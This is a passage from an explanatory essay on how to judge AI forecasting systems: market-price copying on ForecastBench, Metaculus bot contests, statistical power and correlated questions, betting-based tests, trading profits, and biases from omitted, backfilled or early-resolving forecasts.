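| ForecastBench's own models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Displayed price, copied | 70.9 |
| Price on the due date, copied | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

A typical model gets most of its score on these questions from the displayed price. ForecastBench's own models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they aren't shown the price. Seeing it improves their scores by more than 16 points, but they would do better still if they copied it exactly. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 score no higher than the price itself.

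Cassi and the superforecasters both score higher than either price, so copying alone cannot explain their results. Both may still have used the price as a starting point. The institute showed the superforecasters the price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market. Among so many, a few will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

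The test doesn't show that all 442 entries were worse than the displayed price. Dominus describes them as worse than "the price they were handed", but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent. An entry that had copied the displayed price on thousands of questions could therefore have counted as significantly worse than the market.

Before the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is more convincing for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from earlier tournaments. The institute had singled out Cassi because it was leading the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions, so Cassi's result still benefits from being the best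 of many. The superforecasters' result, however, rests on only 57 questions.

A new round of human forecasts would settle more than any reanalysis of the old ones. The institute promised one for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment fears that another single round would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest in which teams can update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

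### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run contests that avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer a random sample of the bots' questions. They have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so they have at least as much news as the professionals. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. It also chooses the ten bots on the bot team by their scores on other questions, so a lucky streak on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

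On a yes/no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the bots' probability is 60% and the professionals' is 70%, the bots score −15.4. If the question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 40% and 30%, and the bots score +28.8.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
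| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. An average of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. An average of −0.26 means a difference of 0.3%.

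In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as finding that professionals led the bots "by a large margin". This was true of the contests up to 2025, but the spring analysis, which Metaculus published in September, did not support it.

In the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, but only four did in the summer. A bot team's score depends on selecting good bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

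The Metaculus Cups are open tournaments in which bots and humans compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that a Preseen bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. He compares these placings to "exhibition results". A leaderboard at one moment is weak evidence of how the same entrants would do on another set of questions, and some of a Cup's many entrants will be lucky. A simpler bot that Metaculus ran came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

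### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too little data to detect one. If two forecasters answer five questions each, the test will almost never find a significant difference, even if one is much better.

In Metaculus's contest for the last quarter of 2024, the professionals led the bots by 8.9 points. That lead was not statistically significant, so the result could have been mistaken for parity. In the next two contests the bots lost by 17.7 and 20.03 points, and both results were significant.

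The interval is more informative than the p-value because it gives the range of differences that fit the data. In summer 2026 it ran from a clear lead for the professionals to a clear lead for the bots. The summer gap was smaller than the spring gap, but its interval was wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the two teams are close. Metaculus likewise said the spring contest "should not be confused with a tie".

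To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would just have passed and the summer result would have failed. With a limit of two points, both would have failed. The institute's p-value of 0.41 for Cassi uses no such limit. It shows that the data are compatible with equality, but they may be just as compatible with a modest lead for either side.

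The recent results still clearly show that the bots have caught up a great deal, because the spring interval excludes a gap anywhere near the 20 points of Q2 2025.

### Why adding to the market price is different from matching it

A forecaster can match the market's score by copying the price, or by making its own forecasts that are equally accurate but wrong in different places. As with Goldman's experts, a copier adds nothing to what the buyer already has, and the buyer can't tell from the score alone which kind of forecaster it is.

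Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them 90% and 50%, and an AI system had given them 50% and 80%.

| Forecast | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| AI system | 50% | 80% | 0.145 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 65% | 0.106 |

The AI system scores worse than the market, but averaging their forecasts gives a better score than either alone because they make large errors on different questions. A system that copied the market would have scored 0.130, better than this one, but averaging it with the market would not have improved the score.

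*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and has a supervising model reconcile them. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, but combining the two did better than the price alone. The same system had equaled superforecasters on ForecastBench in a backtest (a test on past questions), which shows how much the verdict on a forecaster can depend on the baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a live test on 64 markets had too few questions to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

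Copying a crowd also carries a risk when the crowd's forecast is wrong or out of date. Metaculus once optimized a bot's instructions to bring its answers closer to the crowd's. The optimized bot matched the crowd better than the original did, but in a live tournament in fall 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. Metaculus lists several possible reasons, including that some of the crowd forecasts were stale.

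The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters had forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary of the test, the AI system only matched the market. By its own explanation, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast, so the market probably accounted for much of its accuracy. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet recognize where the market was wrong.

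Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article in which the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%. The Fed cut rates, and the superforecasters deserve credit for that forecast, but a forecast of 100% would have earned the worst possible score if the Fed had not cut.

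The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the newspaper's comparison with the AI system covers fewer than twenty. The system also made its forecasts in a backtest, with controls to keep later information out, whereas the market and the superforecasters had made theirs at the time. The result is a reason to doubt that this system adds anything to market prices on interest rates, where traders have a lot of money at stake and follow every statement from the Fed. It is much weaker evidence about subjects with few traders or no market, where a buyer has no good price to copy.

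## How many resolved questions it takes to rule out luck

Fewer than twenty Fed decisions are too few to distinguish a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. The number of questions needed depends mainly on how far apart the two forecasters' probabilities are, and is usually larger than people expect.

### One example in full

Suppose every event in a record has a true probability of 60%. Forecaster A says 60% each time and forecaster B says 50%. B's Brier score is always 0.25, while A scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. A therefore gains 0.09 on B six times in ten and loses 0.11 four times in ten:

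0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question

Nobody could forecast these events better than A, yet A loses to B on 40% of them. The standard deviation of A's gain, a measure of how much it varies from question to question, is about 0.098, almost ten times the average gain.

Luck partly cancels out over many questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average gain (its typical distance from the true value) is 0.098 divided by the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions, the standard error is 0.0098, about as large as A's real advantage, and A will be behind B about 13% of the time.

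A standard two-sided test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when two forecasters are equally good. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. To have 80% power, the test needs enough questions for the true gap to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because luck runs more than 0.84 standard errors against A only 20% of the time. The number of questions is then

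(2.80 × 0.098 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 750

With 300 questions, about as many as in a Metaculus bot tournament, the power is only 42%. With 100 it is 17%. The same formula gives very different answers for other pairs of forecasters:

| True probability, which A states | B's forecast | A's average gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 750 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.0025 | 3,000 |

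If the gap between two forecasters' probabilities is half as large, ruling out luck takes four times as many resolved questions. This makes a narrow lead over the best humans hard to prove, since excellent forecasters will often give similar probabilities.

The professionals' lead of 1.25 points over the bots in spring 2026 came from 99 shared questions. Metaculus's published interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. At three tournaments of that size a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and the bots would be obsolete long before then.

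Results for parts of a record are even weaker evidence because they rest on fewer questions. In the same contest, the bots were 5.02 points behind on the nine multiple-choice questions and 3.47 points ahead on the 21 numeric ones. Short records also produce misleading averages. Two bots that answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 tournament questions had average scores high enough for the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which put these two in 41st and 21st place.

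### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 750 assumes the questions are independent. In practice, one election or war can settle dozens at once, as the conclave settled all hundred questions about the cardinals.

Paleka and colleagues describe a simple model of correlated outcomes. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin before a series of flips. If it lands heads, each later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads; if it lands tails, the chance is one-third. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should give each flip a 50% chance of heads, but the flips will tend to come out alike.

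The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. If the questions come in equal groups, each with its own shared cause, it is

total number ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

The correlation here is between the score gaps on two questions from the same group. For the coin flips it is 1/9, so 100 flips are worth about 8.3 independent questions, 1,000 flips are worth about 8.9, and no number of flips is worth more than nine. A tester would learn far more from a second series with a new hidden coin than from more flips of the first.

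Forecasting questions usually come in smaller groups. If A and B's 750 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would be about as informative as 200 independent questions, and the test would need nearly 2,800 questions to reach 80% power. The loss is smaller if the two forecasters made the same assumption about the shared cause. An election upset would then worsen both their scores, and most of the effect would cancel out in the comparison.

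A tester rarely knows the correlation but can allow for it by grouping:

1. Before looking at any scores, put questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Calculate the average gap between the two forecasters in each group.
3. Run the test on the group averages, as if each group were one question.

Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.02 over 200 questions, and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.007, and the lead would be a convincing 2.8 standard errors. But the questions fall into 20 groups of ten, and the group averages have a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is then 0.06 ÷ √20 = 0.013, and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors.

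Grouping questions by event doesn't account for shared causes that nobody thought of. Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost every question of practical interest, so they recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods. If a forecaster answered every question in September 2024, its answers for spring 2025 and fall 2025 all depended on the same presidential election. A forecaster no better than its rival would lead in all of six independent periods only about one time in 64.

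### Why contests reward gambling

Shared causes also give contestants a reason to be dishonest. Suppose three forecasters compete on 100 flips from the hidden-coin model. One honestly says 50% every time. Another always says 67%, betting that the hidden coin landed heads, and the third always says 33%, betting on tails. The gambler who guessed right will average a logarithmic score of about 0.637 (lower is better), against 0.693 for the honest forecaster and 0.868 for the other gambler. Before the hidden coin is tossed, each gambler's expected score is 0.752, worse than the honest forecaster's, but one of the two gamblers will win about 96% of the time.

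Paleka and colleagues give a realistic example. A system asked in September 2024 whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025 should have estimated the chance under each possible president and averaged the two. But it would have had a better chance of topping the leaderboard if it had picked one candidate and answered every question as if that candidate had already won. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

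Gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of placing near the top of a tournament, even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind each numeric answer, faced 30 weaker players. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time by answering honestly, 16.2% by distorting one answer, and 17.3% by distorting two. They also simulated tournaments of ten yes/no questions. The players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled players who answered honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled players, whose large errors were occasionally lucky.

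These contests can reward dishonest forecasts even when their scoring rules are proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that a proper score rewards honesty if forecasters are paid their scores, but most real contests give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters. A forecaster who needs to finish near the top can gain from a wider spread of possible scores, even if it worsens their average score.

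Longer contests reduce the temptation to distort forecasts. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, forecasters gained much less from distorting a single answer once there were about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that every improvement in score raises the chance of winning. The lottery works less well if the real prize is fame, as it may be for a company that wants to advertise first place.

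The winner of a contest is therefore likely to be overrated. In the coin contest, the winning gambler beats the honest forecaster by about 0.06 per flip, but in a new contest with a new hidden coin the same strategy would lose by about 0.06 on average. This can happen without any AI developer intending it, because if many models have different biases, the one whose bias happens to suit that year's events will rank highest. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently on one version of the future, because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

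### A test by betting

The usual way to report such evidence is a p-value, which few laypeople can interpret. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposes reporting the result of a bet instead. A skeptic can bet against claimed probabilities at the odds they imply. The more the skeptic multiplies the money at risk, the stronger the evidence against those probabilities.

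In the example, B says 50%, so B should be willing to pay double on either outcome. A skeptic who trusts A starts with 1 unit and puts 60% of it on the event and 40% against it. If the event happens, the skeptic has 1.2 units, and if it doesn't, 0.8. The skeptic then bets the new total in the same way on the next question. In general, each question multiplies the money by A's probability for what happened, divided by B's. Anyone with a calculator can follow the total:

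| Events that happened out of 100 | Skeptic's money |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 |
| 55 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 7.5 |
| 65 | 57 |

If B's odds are right, the skeptic has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. If 1,000 skeptics each started with 1 unit and stopped on reaching 20, they would still have 1,000 units between them on average, however long they played, because the bets are fair. That is enough for only 50 of them to hold 20 each. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

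If A's probabilities are right, the skeptic will reach 20 units after about 150 questions on average, but about one skeptic in ten would still have fewer than 20 units after 300 questions.

Multiplying the money by 20 is a demanding standard. Shafer suggests that multiplying it by 5 deserves attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. By his rule for converting p-values, the usual 5% threshold corresponds to multiplying the money by only 3.5. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, uses another rule and gets 3.2.

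A skeptic can also check the total after every question and stop at any time, which an ordinary test doesn't allow. A seller who runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find a difference between two equal forecasters almost one time in five. Betting also reminds laypeople that a good record may be luck, because they know that gamblers sometimes win by chance. As Shafer puts it, "the possibility that I was merely lucky remains stubbornly in everyone's view."

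The skeptic must announce each bet before the outcome and must not treat simultaneous bets as successive ones. Suppose ten questions depend on one election and will all come out the same way. Multiplying the ten results together would give either 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 or 0.8¹⁰ = 0.1. The average would be about 3.1 even if B's 50% was right for every question, which would break the guarantee. The skeptic can preserve it by dividing the money equally among the ten questions, which leaves either 1.2 or 0.8 units at the end.

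### Wrong odds don't make the other forecaster better

The betting test needs 150 questions, while the earlier test needed 750, partly because it is easier to check whether B's odds are right than whether A scores better than B.

Suppose the events really happen 55% of the time. A's 60% and B's 50% are then equally far from the truth, so their expected Brier scores are the same. The skeptic would still have about a 98% chance of eventually reaching 20 units. This doesn't contradict the 1-in-20 limit, which applies only if B's odds are right. The skeptic has correctly found that B is wrong, but a buyer would be mistaken to conclude that A is better.

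Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, similarly distinguish being better at some point from being better on average. They imagine a forecaster who does slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful enough test of the claim that the rival is at least as good every day will eventually reject it, even though the rival is better overall.

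They therefore developed a betting test of the average difference in scores. The test gives an interval for that difference that stays valid however often someone checks it, and it doesn't assume that the questions are alike or that the forecasters' skill stays constant. The interval is wider than an ordinary one because it has to stay valid at every check.

Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game. The lead became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Few forecasters of wars and elections will ever have a record that long, so outsiders can often show that a forecaster is close to the best, but not which of two leading forecasters is better.

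### Trading profits as evidence

Trading on a prediction market is a betting test with real money, in which the market takes B's place. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that the founder of Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the money by about 57,000. If the market's odds had always been right and nobody had added money along the way, the chance of such a gain would have been at most 1 in 57,000. Luck is a poor explanation, even allowing for the unlucky traders who had no such gain to report.

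Profits also help expose forecasters that copy the market, because a forecaster that only repeats the market price can't make money by trading at it. Paleka and colleagues would ideally like developers to test their finished systems by trading for profit on live markets, and to report the results separately by subject and forecast horizon.

A large profit doesn't show that a system forecasts better than the best humans. Alexander suggests that AI traders win partly because they are fast and diligent. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out the right odds, and can invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects itself. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Its profits may come from prices that nobody else had taken the time to correct, so they are weak evidence of how well it would forecast on a question that experts have already studied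 carefully.

Thin markets also limit what a trader can earn. A forecaster that spots a price 20 points off may find only $100 of contracts on offer at that price. The Preseen founder told Alexander that the AI couldn't repeat its gains, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and now had to compete with similar systems. So a fall in profits would not show that its forecasts had got worse.

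Fees can hide skill completely. If a contract costs 50 cents plus a 3-cent fee and has a 52% chance of paying a dollar, a trader who knows the true chance is more accurate than the market but would lose an average of one cent per contract by buying. A profit after fees is therefore good evidence that some prices were wrong, but a loss is weak evidence about accuracy.

Risk-taking can look like skill. A trader who pays 97 cents for contracts that have a 96% chance of paying a dollar loses an average of one cent on each. But 44% of such traders would win all of their first 20 bets and could show steadily rising profits. Other traders stake so much on one election that their return depends almost entirely on that one question, however many small trades they also make.

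Investors account for luck by comparing a return with how much it varies. FutureSearch's founder told Alexander that its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. If that lead typically varied by 20 percentage points from year to year, a 25-point lead in one year would be 1.25 standard errors above zero, well short of statistical significance. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to see every trade, its size, the fees, and any money the company had added or withdrawn.

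## Forecasts left out of the record

A list of real, correctly scored forecasts can still mislead if someone has left others out. Omissions are harmless when they have nothing to do with the outcomes. If a company drops all its sports questions in January, before any of them resolve, its record gets shorter but still fairly reflects its skill on other subjects. If it drops them in December, after seeing those forecasts fail, its overall score will look better than it should.

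### Hidden misses

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is overconfident, and its Brier score is 0.22. If it deletes 15 of its 30 misses, 85 forecasts remain, and 82% of those events happened. It now looks slightly too cautious, and its Brier score improves to 0.146.

Comparing the forecaster with a rival on the same questions doesn't expose the deletion. Suppose the rival said 70% every time, which was exactly right:

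| | All 100 questions | After deleting 15 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 70% | 82% |
| Brier score of the forecaster (80%) | 0.220 | 0.146 |
| Brier score of the rival (70%) | 0.210 | 0.161 |

The rival wins on the full list but loses on the edited one, because its lower probability scored better on the deleted questions.

A very confident forecaster needs to delete even fewer forecasts. If it gives each of 100 events a 99% chance and three don't happen, its average logarithmic score is 0.148. Deleting those three misses improves the score to 0.010.

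### Published and unpublished drug trials

Hidden misses have been measured well in medicine. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency's files include failures that never reached the medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

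| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. By the FDA's assessment, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, were positive. Unpublished trials therefore account for about half of the gap between 94% and 51%, and articles that described results more favorably than the FDA did account for the rest.

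The drugs' average advantage over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The comparison can't show whether the companies never submitted the missing articles or editors rejected them, but either way, journal readers saw the larger figure.

In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them not positive, and journals reported seven of those 15 faithfully (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's count). Six of the other eight never appeared in a journal. The remaining two appeared only in a combined analysis, which replaced the planned method of handling dropouts and showed a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit was not significant.

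The journals exaggerated the effect of the newer drugs by half as much as that of the older ones. New rules on registering trials may have helped, but companies also knew by then that researchers were checking.

### Vague wording and easy questions

Vague questions let a forecaster describe its failures as successes, as the journals did with 11 of the antidepressant trials. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the human superforecaster who put the chance of halving colds at 5–10% said the number depended on an ambiguity in the wording. The goal could mean half as many colds or half as many people who catch one. If only one of these happens by 2040, a forecaster that can choose the meaning afterwards could defend almost any number it gave.

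In the example of the 100 forecasts at 80%, suppose the forecaster keeps every forecast but reinterprets ten misses as hits. The record now lists 80 of the 100 events as having happened, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Counting the forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because none are missing. An outsider would have to read the questions and check how they resolved.

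A forecaster that revises its forecasts can also choose which version to quote. Suppose it faces a series of even-odds questions and forecasts 60% in March and 40% in April for each one. If it later quotes whichever forecast was closer to the outcome, it can claim to have been on the right side of 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.16, without knowing anything about the questions. To prevent this, the rules must specify beforehand which forecast counts, such as the first one or the average over all days.

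A forecaster can also improve its overall scores by padding its record with easy questions. Suppose it has a Brier score of 0.20 on 100 hard questions and is on the right side of 50% on 70 of them. It then adds forecasts of 300 near-certain events, giving each a 99% probability, and 297 happen. It can now advertise 92% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.057.

A baseline does help here. Someone who said 50% on the hard questions and 99% on the easy ones would have scored 0.070. Against this baseline, the forecaster's skill is 18%, close to its 20% on the hard questions alone. The correction works because both forecasters answered the easy questions. A baseline can't correct for misses that have been removed from both records.

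### Winners picked from a crowd

A swindler writes to 1,024 people about whether a share price will rise next week. Half the letters predict a rise and half a fall. The next week the swindler writes only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, and again predicts a rise to half of them and a fall to the rest. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row.

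That person may calculate that a guesser would do this well only once in 1,024 attempts. This would be strong evidence if the sender had made only ten predictions, but the sender made 2,046, of which 1,023 were wrong. The recipient can't discover the other letters by checking these ten, however carefully.

The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 people each guess ten times, on average one will get all ten right and may sincerely believe in their own skill.

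Investment companies have used a similar method, called incubation, to launch mutual funds. *Star Creation* describes how a company starts several funds out of public view, markets the ones that do well and quietly closes the rest. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened to the public, and then their advantage disappeared.

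Shirley and Stark (2016) found in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* that many of the incubated funds companies released had performed badly during incubation. Companies tended to launch these when that type of fund was popular with investors. The average incubated fund still looked better than it was, but having been incubated doesn't prove that a fund's good results were luck.

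AI companies can do the same with versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

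Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. 404 Media reports that Chatbot Arena accepted some of the criticisms but said some of the numbers were wrong.

Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, but the arithmetic is the same for forecasts. Suppose a company tests 27 versions on 300 questions, and none is really better than the baseline. Suppose also that luck affects each version independently, and as much as it affected forecaster A's lead over B in the earlier example. The best version will then beat the baseline by about 0.011 on average, which is more than A's real advantage of 0.01. There is also about an even chance that at least one version will show a "significant" lead. The effect is smaller if the versions are similar enough that they tend to be lucky on the same questions.

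Choosing the best of 27 versions is sensible engineering, but the company then needs to test that version on new questions. Otherwise outsiders would have to correct for the number of versions, as Dominus did for the 527 ForecastBench entries, and they can't do this if the company keeps the number secret.

Buyers should treat contest results with the same caution. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that only two humans and two AI systems from the top ten of the spring Metaculus Cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. Preseen's bot, which had come third in the spring, was 40th. If the company advertises the third-place finish, a buyer should ask how many bots and contests it has entered.

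### Founders' success stories

Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them at a conference, so visitors hear disproportionately about systems that made money. How much this matters depends on how unlikely the reported gain was.

Luck is still a poor explanation for Preseen's 57,000-fold gain on Kalshi, because it would require tens of thousands of other traders to have tried and failed.

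FutureSearch's reported 25% lead over the stock market is easier to explain by selection. If such leads typically vary by 20 percentage points a year, as assumed earlier, a company with no skill has about an 11% chance of doing this well in one year. Among 20 such companies, about two could report a similar lead.

Alexander acknowledges that luck could explain the result but adds that the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Suppose each of the three successes had an 11% chance of happening by luck, and they were independent. If the company tried only three markets, the chance of succeeding in all three is about 1 in 850. If it tried ten and mentioned only the successes, the chance of at least three successes is about 8%.

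### Past results added after a good run

Hedge funds, which are private investment funds, choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases. They report mainly to attract investors, so they tend to join after a good period, and they can then add their earlier returns, which is called backfilling. An AI company would be backfilling if it launched a public record and filled it with private forecasts from the previous year.

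In *The Fix is In*, Jorion and Schwarz (2017) found that about 40% of the returns in two large databases were backfilled. Funds' returns were about 3% a year above the average for their type before they joined a database and about 3% below it afterwards.

Researchers often try to remove this bias by ignoring each fund's first one or two years. This can miss some backfilled returns, because the median fund had backfilled 16 months but about a tenth had backfilled more than six years. In one of the databases, the average return was 10.2% a year with everything included and 8.8% without each fund's first two years. It fell to 5.7% when Jorion and Schwarz counted only the returns after each fund had joined the database.

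Young and small funds also seemed to do better than old and large ones, but this advantage largely disappeared after the correction for backfilling. New AI forecasting companies might look better than established ones for the same reason. Some evidence of skill survived the correction, since funds that had recently done well still beat those that had done badly by almost as much as before.

Databases can also lose funds that fail. Getmansky, Lee and Lo (2015), in *Hedge Funds*, corrected the returns for 1996–2014 for both problems:

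| Returns included | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| Surviving funds, with backfilled returns | 12.6% |
| Surviving and failed funds, with backfilled returns | 9.7% |
| Surviving funds, without backfilled returns | 11.5% |
| Surviving and failed funds, without backfilled returns | 6.3% |

The two corrections lower the average by 2.9 and 1.1 points when made separately, but by 6.3 points when made together. One reason is that the failed funds had also backfilled good returns, so adding those funds without removing their backfilled returns corrects only part of the problem. Some very successful funds never report because they don't need new investors, but Getmansky and colleagues conclude that missing failures have the larger effect.

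### Questions that resolve early

A record can mislead even if nobody has tried to improve it. A question such as "Will this happen within five years?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only after the five years are up.

Suppose there are 100 such questions, and 20 of the events happen, four each year. One forecaster rightly gave each event a 20% chance, and another gave each a 60% chance.

| End of year | Questions resolved | Resolved Yes | Brier score of the 20% forecaster | Brier score of the 60% forecaster |
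|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

For four years the worse forecaster appears far better, and each new result makes this wrong ranking look more certain. The ranking reverses only when the record includes the 80 events that didn't happen.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Counting those 35 raised the share of events that happened, relative to the forecasts,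 by 1.47 percentage points.

This distortion is small in a large, old record, but it could be much larger for a new AI forecaster that has been answering five-year questions for only one year. The bias usually favors forecasters who expect dramatic change. Rewording the questions doesn't remove the bias. For example, "Will the treaty remain in force until 2031?" can resolve early only if the treaty ends.

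Lehmann recommends counting only questions whose original deadlines have passed, even if this means ignoring outcomes that everyone already knows. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias from questions that resolve early. But some deadlines are too far away for waiting to be practical. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had estimated a less than 10% chance of one above magnitude 6.7. The full set of forecasts can't be scored fairly until 2038.

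Separate forecasts for each year would solve this problem. In the example, suppose the two forecasters had spread their probabilities evenly over the five years, so that one gave each event a 4% chance of happening in the first year and the other gave it 12%. All 100 first-year forecasts could be scored after twelve months, and the better forecaster would already be ahead, with a score of 0.038 against 0.045.

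### Signs that forecasts are missing

The most useful number to ask for is the total number of forecasts. Suppose a company says it has made 400 forecasts on questions that have now resolved, but shows only 300, with an average Brier score of 0.15. Depending on the missing 100, its full score could be from 0.11 to 0.36, so an outsider can't rule out that it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Without the total, an outsider can't calculate this range.

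Serial numbers can help if the company won't give a total. If the published forecasts have numbers as high as 900 but there are only 300 of them, the company should explain the gaps. Jorion and Schwarz similarly used numbering to estimate when a hedge fund had joined a database that didn't provide the date, because databases number funds roughly in the order they join.

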